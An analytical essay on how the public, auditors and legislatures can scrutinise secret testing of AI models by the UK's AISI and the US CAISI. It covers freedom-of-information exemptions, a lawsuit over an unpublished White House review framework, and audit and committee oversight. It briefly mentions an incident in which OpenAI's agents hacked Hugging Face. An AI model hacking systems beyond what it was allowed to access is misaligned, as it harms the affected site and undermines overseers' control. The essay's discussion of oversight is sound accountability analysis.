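Another requester asked about an invitation-only conference that AISI was planning in San Francisco. DSIT's *Response* (2024) explained how the department was choosing guests and who would pay for their travel, but withheld the invitees' names as personal data. The requester had also offered to accept the names of their organisations, which are not personal data. DSIT left those out too, giving no reason beyond saying that it was mainly inviting companies that had signed a set of safety commitments.

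The third request was for the declarations of interest of two government advisers, including Matt Clifford's for his role at AISI. On the twentieth working day, DSIT published Clifford's declaration on the government's website and then refused to send it, because section 21 exempts information that the requester can get elsewhere. The refusal was a technicality, since the request had got the declaration published. DSIT's *Response* (2024) also included Clifford's appointment papers, but not the value of anyone's shares. DSIT didn't say how many conflicts of interest it had found in Clifford's case because it didn't have a total.

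A complaint to the ICO can lead to the release of information even when the complaint fails. DSIT refused on national security grounds to release a report connected with the 2024 general election. During the ICO's investigation, DSIT released a redacted version and other information it had withheld. The Commissioner then allowed DSIT to withhold the redacted passages, according to the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). That decision came sixteen months after the election, and the dispute has since gone to the tribunal.

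### An invented request about one model

Suppose a citizen writes to the Cabinet Office about Heron, an imaginary chatbot that an American company released three months ago. The citizen asks how much AISI spent testing Heron, whether it tested Heron before release, what the result was, and which test questions it used.

The cost should be the easiest to get. The likely obstacle is bookkeeping. If AISI records its computing bills by month instead of by model, the Cabinet Office can truthfully answer that it doesn't hold the figure, but the citizen could then ask for the monthly totals. A contractor's daily rate might be withheld under section 43, since its competitors could use it.

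The second question is whether the test took place at all. The Act lets a department refuse to confirm or deny that it holds information if confirming it would cause the harm an exemption is meant to prevent. Such a refusal would probably succeed for an unreleased model, but it is harder to justify for Heron, which is already on sale. The Cabinet Office also volunteered to ITPro that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That doesn't oblige it to answer about Heron, but it makes it harder to argue that such answers harm anyone.

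The law is least predictable for the test result. Section 41 covers only information that the department obtained from somebody else, so it may cover safeguards the company described to AISI in confidence, but not the score, which AISI produced itself. The Cabinet Office would need another exemption to withhold the score. It could argue under section 43 that publishing a bad score would drive away the company's customers, and the citizen could reply that customers have a strong interest in knowing about it. Section 35 might apply if ministers were using the result to write a new policy. But once they have decided on the policy, that exemption no longer covers statistics that informed the decision, and a test score might count as a statistic.

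AISI could also rely on section 22A, which exempts findings from a continuing research programme if the public body intends to publish a report and early release would harm the research. The public interest test applies to this exemption too. The exemption is reasonable for a study due out next month, but it would be less convincing if AISI had no publication date for its work on Heron.

Citizens can realistically hope for, at most, a summary of the result with the technical details removed. The Act gives a right to information, not to whole documents, so one dangerous paragraph does not justify withholding the rest of a report.

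The Cabinet Office would almost certainly refuse to release the test questions, and would usually be right to do so. If the questions ask for help with a weapon, section 24 applies, as do the exemptions for preventing crime and protecting public safety. Questions about harmless subjects are harder to withhold on those grounds, so the Cabinet Office would have to argue that releasing them would spoil a test AISI still uses.

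Perhaps the citizen should also have asked for the access agreement between AISI and the company. In 2006, in a case about an airport's contract with Ryanair, a tribunal decided that contract terms are not normally information one side obtained from the other. Section 41 would therefore be unlikely to cover the agreement as a whole. Section 43 might cover parts of it, but probably not a clause on who may check a draft report.

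An appeal could easily take longer than Heron stays on the market. The ICO and the tribunal also judge a refusal by the circumstances when the department made it, so it doesn't help the citizen if the information has since become harmless. It may be quicker to wait a few months and send the request again.

### The EU's access rules

The European Commission's AI Office falls under a 2001 regulation on access to EU documents. EU citizens and residents can request a document and should get an answer within 15 working days. If the Commission refuses twice, the requester can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can only make recommendations, or go to the EU's General Court.

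The regulation favours secrecy more than the British Act does. Once the Commission has shown that releasing a document would harm public security or international relations, it does not weigh the public interest in disclosure. If release would harm commercial interests or investigations, the Commission must release the document only if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, so it can withhold the document when the interests are evenly balanced. EU courts have also let the Commission presume that whole files from some kinds of investigation are confidential, which could affect requests about tests of AI models. If a document is classified at one of the higher levels, the Commission needs the consent of whoever produced it before releasing it.

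### How American requests differ

The US Freedom of Information Act gives agencies 20 working days to respond to a request, but they often miss the deadline by months. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that people made a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, up by a million from a decade earlier, and that the backlog had reached a new high in 2025. At the Department of Education, even simple requests took an average of 171 days.

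Four of the Act's nine exemptions matter most for AI testing:

- Exemption 1 covers classified information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) explained that the information must meet the criteria in the president's order on classification and that officials must have properly classified it. It isn't enough for a document to be sensitive.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as intelligence "sources and methods". It often overlaps with Exemption 1. Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which both came down to whether release would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.
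- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, a company no longer has to show that release would do it substantial competitive harm. It mainly has to show that it normally keeps the information private.
- Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including legal advice and discussions before a decision. The Freedom of the Press Foundation relays a common complaint that it should be called the "withhold it because you want to" exemption, and points out that agencies may release internal discussions even when it applies.

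None of these four exemptions has a public interest test like the British one. An American requester can't obtain a classified report by showing that the public badly needs it. Since 2016, an agency has had to foresee actual harm from disclosure before using most exemptions, but it doesn't have to weigh that harm against the benefits.

The agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If the requester sues, the agency usually has to produce a Vaughn index, a list that describes each document it is withholding and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The index is named after Robert Vaughn, a law professor who sued for government personnel evaluations in the early 1970s. The court in his case recognized that a requester can't contest the withholding of a document without knowing what it is. The index is a form of second-order publicity,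 meaning disclosure about what is being kept secret, and a judge can enforce it.

The United States has no body like the ICO that can order disclosure. A requester appeals within the agency and then has to sue, which is expensive but can work. In May 2026 a federal judge gave three departments until 1 July to finish searching for records the Democratic National Committee had requested, and ordered them to hand over 500 pages a month for each request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Ordered to Fulfill DNC's Records Inquiry* (2026).

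### The lawsuit over the White House's review framework

The main American lawsuit over secret AI testing is about the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, written under Executive Order 14409. In early August 2026, an unnamed official told reporters that records being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On 7 August, the non-profit group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government had set up with AI companies to find and repair software flaws. It also asked the agencies to process its request ahead of others.

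Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, on 1 September. Neither NIST nor CAISI is a defendant. The 20 working days allowed for responding to the requests had not quite passed, but agencies have only ten days to decide whether to speed up a request, and none had agreed to do so. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) reports that ONCD had cited "limited resources" in saying it needed more time and that no agency had produced any records.

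Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) stresses that the group wanted the procedure, not the classified benchmarks or the threshold for a covered model. The group argued that the case was urgent because companies release new models every few weeks, so the rules might shape several releases before an ordinary lawsuit ended. It also pointed out that OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed accounts of a serious hacking incident within about six weeks, and argued that evaluators needed to know whether the government was testing for the same problem. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to make the agencies finish their search by 15 September and provide the records, with a Vaughn index, by the end of the month.

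Eight days after the suit began, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to President Trump asking for the framework's release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the signatories included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and the consumer group Public Citizen. The organisations accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but not its standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that showing the rules only to the largest developers could help those companies keep smaller ones out, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules.

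The first records arrived quickly. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described 132 pages from the White House science office, nearly all blanked out. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, could learn little from them except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

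The two sides also reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on the 15th, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, its "trusted partners" (organisations that may use a new model before its general release), the GOLD EAGLE terms that the government had given to companies, and the legal authority for both programmes.

On 30 October, ONCD replied for all four defendants and released nothing. Agreements like the one reached in September usually settle what an agency will search for and when it will reply, but leave it free to claim exemptions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* nevertheless presents the reply as a refusal despite the agreement. The Vaughn index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review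 Framework* (2026).

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

ONCD said that it could not reasonably separate and release any part of these records. On 6 November, Bot Mutiny reported that it had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

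### How good the government's grounds are

The claim that the framework is classified is surprising, given the official's remark in August and an executive order that classified only the benchmarking process. The official may have been careless, or somebody may have classified the framework later. The order on classification allows officials to classify documents after a request arrives, but only one at a time and under a senior official's direction. A judge could ask when the framework was classified and who approved it.

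Exemption 3 looks weaker. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government, but the framework is a set of rules the government wrote and shared with companies. It may quote something a company supplied, but that would hardly justify withholding all seven pages.

Exemption 5 is also hard to apply to a finished policy, because it protects the discussion before a decision much better than the decision itself. It generally doesn't cover documents that officials have given to outsiders with their own interests. ONCD also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed it widely as policy.

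The government can withhold the whole framework if a judge accepts that any one of its three grounds covers all of it. If, hypothetically, each ground independently had a 30% chance of persuading the judge, the chance that all three fail would be 0.7³, or about 34%, so the government would win about two times in three. This helps explain why agencies claim several exemptions at once.

The government has better grounds for withholding the other records. It says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which companies normally keep private, though it could still reveal how many partners there are and how it chooses them. Exemption 5 exists to protect documents like a draft executive order that contains legal discussion. But this draft, from nine days before the president signed the final order, is the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the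 two programmes, so the public still doesn't know what the government thinks that authority is.

Even so, Protect Democracy had to sue to get the index. Its earliest listed messages about trusted partners are from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished the rules. The index lists no terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE. Either the government gave the companies no written terms or the search missed those documents.

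### Requests to NIST and the White House

None of the 30 records is a CAISI test report, so the case is weak evidence of how NIST would answer a request for one. CAISI leads unclassified testing, so Exemption 1 should cover only the part of its work that involves classified information. Exemption 4 would protect what a developer told CAISI about its model. It applies less clearly to CAISI's own scores, because the government produced them, although a judge might agree that some scores would reveal a company's secrets. NIST could also use Exemption 5 to withhold a report that advised officials on a decision they had not yet made.

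The instruction to pause CAISI's public reports is not an exemption under freedom of information law. NIST can follow it by publishing nothing on its website, but it still has to answer requests and cite a legal ground for each refusal. A good first request would be for a list of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026, with the names of any models now on sale. NIST presumably has this list, since it published the total.

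Whether the Act covers CAISI officials' records also depends on where those officials work. The Act covers the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House science office, but courts have held that it doesn't cover the president's closest staff in the White House Office. ONCD does not process requests for that office, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page. If the senior CAISI officials who were reportedly moving to the White House joined the president's closest staff, the Act would not cover the records they keep there. A requester could still ask NIST for any copies it holds.

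## Audit and scrutiny by legislatures

Auditors and legislative committees can sometimes read material that is withheld from information requests. The case for keeping test results secret depends on someone doing this review. Several bodies in Britain and the United States could do it, but few have examined AISI or CAISI closely.

### Who answers for AISI's money

The Treasury appoints the most senior civil servant in each British department as its accounting officer, who is personally accountable to Parliament for spending public money properly and getting value for it. DSIT (2026) described how this worked in a statement that its accounting officer, Emran Mian, signed a week before the government broke up the department.

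An accounting officer can see all of AISI's files, including secret ones. If a minister orders spending that the officer thinks is poor value, the officer must ask for a written instruction and send that instruction to the auditor, in confidence if the subject is secret. But the accounting officer also runs the department, so this check is internal. The government's internal auditors are an internal check too, since they report to a departmental committee, not to the public.

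Arm's-length bodies, which are separate from their parent department, usually have their own accounting officer, but AISI has never had one. When AISI moved in July 2026, responsibility for its money passed to the Cabinet Office, which also leads the civil service's adoption of AI.

The National Audit Office (NAO) independently audits every department's accounts and chooses programmes to examine for value for money. By law it can see any document a department holds that it reasonably needs, including secret ones. It could therefore read AISI's copy of an access agreement with a company, though it couldn't demand papers from the company itself. The NAO is not allowed to question the merits of a policy, so it could report that AISI had too few models to test, but not that Parliament should make testing compulsory.

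The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs with a chair from the opposition, questions accounting officers about what the NAO finds. It can ask for secret papers, but only the whole House of Commons can order a minister to produce them.

Neither the NAO nor the committee appears to have published a study of AISI. The NAO's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) shows AISI on the department's organisation chart, but its breakdown of spending has no line for the institute. Both bodies have reported on a different subject, how government departments use AI.

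### Three ways to check a secret test

Suppose AISI spends £2 million testing an unreleased model and concludes that the model's safeguards would stop a beginner from making a weapon. The model's name and the result are secret. Auditors and scientists could check different things about this test.

| Check | Question | What it could establish here |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Did AISI spend the money lawfully and record it correctly? | The £2 million went to real staff and suppliers |
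| Value-for-money audit | Was the spending economical, efficient and effective? | AISI paid a fair price, and the company received the findings in time to use them |
| Scientific review | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | The testers tried hard enough to defeat the safeguards and scored the answers correctly |

A clean financial audit of the department would provide almost no information about AISI. Auditors look mainly for errors big enough to mislead a reader of the accounts, and often set the threshold at around 1% of spending. According to the NAO, DSIT and its agencies spent £14.2 billion in 2024–25. One percent of that is £142 million, more than twice AISI's budget for the following year. Even if the auditors used only the core department's £3.1 billion, the threshold would be £31 million. Auditors also look for smaller unlawful payments, but they could approve the accounts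 without examining any of AISI's files.

Taxpayers would learn more from a value-for-money audit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The NAO could sample these and ask how serious each was, whether the company already knew about it and how soon the company fixed it. It could then publish the totals without naming companies.

An auditor who assumes that the test result is correct can badly misjudge the test's value. If AISI wrongly concluded that the safeguards worked, a quick and cheap test would look like excellent value.

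Only a scientific review would catch that mistake, and it could be small. If AISI had scored 5% of its test runs wrongly, a reviewer who read 60 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 60 were scored correctly is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Discovering an attack that AISI's testers never tried is much harder. The reviewers would need the model itself, which the company might refuse to supply.

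No British body has a legal duty to review AISI's science. AISI said it wanted METR to review the July 2026 testing incident, which is the closest thing so far to such a review, but AISI chose both the reviewer and the subject.

### Which committee of MPs covers AISI

Until September 2026 the Commons science committee was responsible for scrutinising DSIT, and therefore AISI. In 2024 it pressed ministers on which companies were giving AISI their models, but did not get the names. After DSIT closed, the committee's official remit was due to shrink to the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee scrutinises the business department. AISI falls outside both remits because it is now in the Cabinet Office, which a third committee, on public administration, normally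 covers.

Committees often look beyond their remits. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what companies had to report after incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. On 15 September the committee held a hearing on the UK government's reorganisation. The witnesses came from think tanks, scientific bodies and a start-up group, but none came from AISI.

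Narayan's written statement of 7 September covered AISI's own incident, which AISI had made public a month earlier. MPs have to wait for another opportunity to question a minister about a written statement.

The business committee has done the most to question AISI directly. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told AISI's director that its slow response was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". AISI gave evidence in public five weeks later, after MPs had heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to keep its inquiry open so it can return to questions witnesses have not answered. This suits AISI's work because answering a question about an unreleased model may be harmless six months later.

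These hearings are limited because civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, and MPs have no right to see AISI's transcripts. MPs may also find it hard to identify the right minister. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) pointed out that AI policy was now spread over several departments, and that it was unclear how much of it Narayan would oversee day to day.

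Parliament has one committee designed to handle secret material, the Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister nominates its members from both Houses, and Parliament appoints them. The committee can require information from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, though a minister may withhold some of it. Under a 2013 agreement with the prime minister, it also oversees security work in a few other parts of government. AISI didn't exist then, and the committee appears never to have published a report on it.

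The intelligence committee could still examine some of AISI's work. Kyle (2025) told the science committee that AISI was building on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is part of GCHQ, so the intelligence committee could ask GCHQ about any tests the centre had run with AISI. The prime minister and the intelligence committee could also add AISI's security work to their agreement without a new law.

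### Who can examine CAISI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue for them, but the president can block some requests and the right is weaker for intelligence work. Staff with security clearance can read classified papers, then write one report for Congress and another for the public.

The Commerce Department also has an inspector general, who can see all the department's records and order companies to produce documents, which the NAO cannot do. To check whether a developer had fixed a weakness, the inspector general could demand the company's records as well as CAISI's. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump removed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. The Commerce inspector general also has no authority over White House staff, so if CAISI's officials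 take informal direction from the White House, an audit might not be able to trace it.

Neither the GAO nor the inspector general appears to have published an audit devoted to CAISI. Transformer puts CAISI's budget this year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

The House science committee and the Senate commerce committee oversee NIST, and both can subpoena testimony and documents. In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research for the new American institute. They complained about a lack of transparency and warned that much AI safety research had not been through proper peer review.

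Since CAISI's reports were halted, most scrutiny of it has come in letters from individual members of Congress, such as Ted Budd and Ro Khanna. Officials can ignore a letter much more easily than a subpoena, and the majority party decides whether a committee issues a subpoena.

Oversight of secret testing is also split. The intelligence committees oversee the National Security Agency's classified assessments of AI models, while the science and commerce committees oversee CAISI's ordinary work. If the two agencies reached opposite conclusions about the same model, perhaps no committee would see both reports.

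### What the intelligence agencies publish

In some ways the public gets a better account of spy agencies' money than of AISI's, even though the agencies have more to keep secret. Since 2007 American law has required the government to publish the total budget of its main intelligence programme each year, which was $76.5 billion in 2024. In Britain, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ publish a joint financial statement, which the NAO audits. Taxpayers can see the total that the three agencies actually spent, but for AISI they can find only what the government planned to spend.

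Auditors with security clearance can also criticise a secret agency in public. In 2003 the NAO reported that the estimated cost of moving GCHQ's computer systems to new headquarters without interrupting the agency's work had risen from £41 million to more than £300 million. Readers could see that the budget had gone badly wrong without learning what the computers did.

The Intelligence and Security Committee marks the gaps in its published reports with asterisks. The prime minister can insist on removing a passage, but the law requires the committee to disclose that it has removed something. This requirement doesn't prevent delay. The committee sent its report on Russia to the prime minister's office in October 2019, two months before a general election, and voters could not read it until July 2020.

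All these practices would work for an AI safety institute. An auditor could examine AISI's computing contracts as easily as GCHQ's, and a committee could mark in its report where it had cut a description of an attack. Overseers of AI safety institutes and of intelligence agencies also face the same difficulty with material from foreign partners, which is subject to originator control.

The comparison with intelligence agencies fails for AISI's scientific work. An intelligence report is useful if it helps a minister make a better decision, and few other people need to read it. AISI wants developers, other institutes and university researchers to use its methods and findings. To build on a result, they need enough detail to repeat the test or find a mistake in it, and a committee of MPs' finding that AISI is well run doesn't provide that. An institute should therefore publish by default and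 justify each thing it withholds, even though secrecy is a reasonable default for a spy agency.

Another difference is that the target of a spying operation usually doesn't know about it, whereas a developer normally sees AISI's findings about its model and can complain if they are wrong. This is a useful check on unfair criticism, but a developer has little reason to complain about a mistake that makes its model look safer than it is.

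Nuclear weapons laboratories are a better model for checking secret science. American law requires them to set up "red teams" of experts to challenge their yearly assessments of whether the warheads still work. These experts are cleared to see the evidence and know enough to dispute it. AISI and CAISI could review each other's work in a similar way, provided they agreed in advance that each country's overseers could read the criticism.

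### Proposals to put the institutes into law

In January 2025 the British government promised to establish AISI by act of Parliament to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports of a bill that would also make companies' voluntary safety promises binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body.

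The government soon moved away from the promise. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers, and a junior minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems. Kyle's former department gave the House of Lords a similar answer in October. The MP's question differed slightly from the original promise, since an act could establish AISI and require it to report to Parliament without giving it any power over companies.

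That distinction also matters for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of ten gaps in British AI policy. The list includes the lack of compulsory incident reporting and the lack of independent checks on safety claims. These duties would fall mainly on developers. None of the ten headings covers what AISI itself should have to report to Parliament, although the committee insisted that decisions about acceptable risks should rest with a government "accountable to Parliament".

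If AISI became an arm's-length body, its financial reporting would improve almost automatically. Under the rules DSIT described, such a body normally has an independent board and its own accounting officer. AISI would also probably publish its own accounts, as ARIA does, but these changes would not require it to publish test results.

Two American proposals would define CAISI's role in law. Transformer reports that the House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026. It would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, move CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license private organisations that audit AI models. Transformer does not mention a duty to report test results to Congress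 in either proposal.

The best argument for legislation is that an institute without a statute depends too heavily on whoever is in office. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's head after four days. British ministers changed AISI's remit by announcement. A law would make changes to an institute's remit slower and more public, and might help it recruit people who want job security. It wouldn't necessarily protect a director unless it also limited the government's power to dismiss one.

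There are also reasonable arguments against making AISI a separate statutory body. AI changes quickly, and a remit that Parliament wrote in 2023 might have needed rewriting already. A separate body would also need a board, accountants and reports. The NAO has found that some of the government's accountability rules suit small bodies poorly, and AISI would be one. A statute would not guarantee openness either, since ARIA has one and is still outside freedom of information law.

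Most of these objections concern a new organisation or a fixed remit, so they are much weaker against a reporting duty. Parliament could require the minister responsible for AISI to report each year on its actual spending, the number of models it tested and its reasons for withholding results, without moving AISI out of its department. Congress could attach a similar requirement to CAISI's funding without passing either of the larger bills.

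### Can closed overseers stay independent?

Two reports by the Intelligence and Security Committee give some support to Sagar's worry that closed committees merely move the problem. In 2007 the committee reported no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of prisoners to places where they risked torture. In 2018 it reported that the agencies had paid, or offered to pay, for other countries' rendition operations in three cases.

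The first committee may have learned too little because the people it asked didn't tell it enough, rather than because it was too friendly to the agencies. Parliament strengthened the committee's powers in 2013, and the committee saw far more of the agencies' own records in the later inquiry. That inquiry still ended early, because the government would not let the committee question the officers it wanted to hear from. For AISI, this suggests that a right to read transcripts and interview testers matters at least as much as choosing tough-minded overseers.

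The US Senate's investigation of the CIA's interrogation programme shows that determined overseers with access to raw records can test an agency's claims about secret work. Committee staff went through more than six million pages and compared 20 successes the CIA had attributed to its methods with the agency's internal messages. They concluded that the claims were wrong, though most Republicans on the committee disputed this. CIA employees searched computers that the Senate staff were using, and the agency's director later apologised. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages, with the redactions visible.

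An overseer could compare AISI's reports with its transcripts in much the same way. But the Senate study took more than three years to write and nearly two more to reach the public, and few AI models stay important for that long. Regular checks of small samples would be more useful to taxpayers than one large investigation.

The lack of expertise is harder to fix. Legislators can't be expected to judge whether a biology test was hard enough, and the people who can judge this often work for AI companies or used to. Overseers can hire some help. The GAO has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019, the NAO can bring in outside specialists, and a panel of technical experts advises the judge who oversees Britain's surveillance powers. But an expert who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on its model, and security clearance rules further shrink the pool of reviewers.

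Non-experts can still find some important faults. If AISI tested one company's model for six weeks and another's for three days, or left a warning in the full report out of the public summary, an MP could ask why without understanding virology. Seven of the eleven members of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee belong to the governing party, so it would also help if a minority of members could publish their disagreement.

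Citizens would still have trouble telling whether a closed scientific panel was competent. The National Audit Office could test the panel by inserting ten known mistakes, such as a failed attack recorded as a success, into copies of the files the panel reviews. It could later publish how many the panel caught. The public would have some reason to trust the panel's opinion of the real tests if it caught nine, but Parliament should find a better panel if it caught only two.
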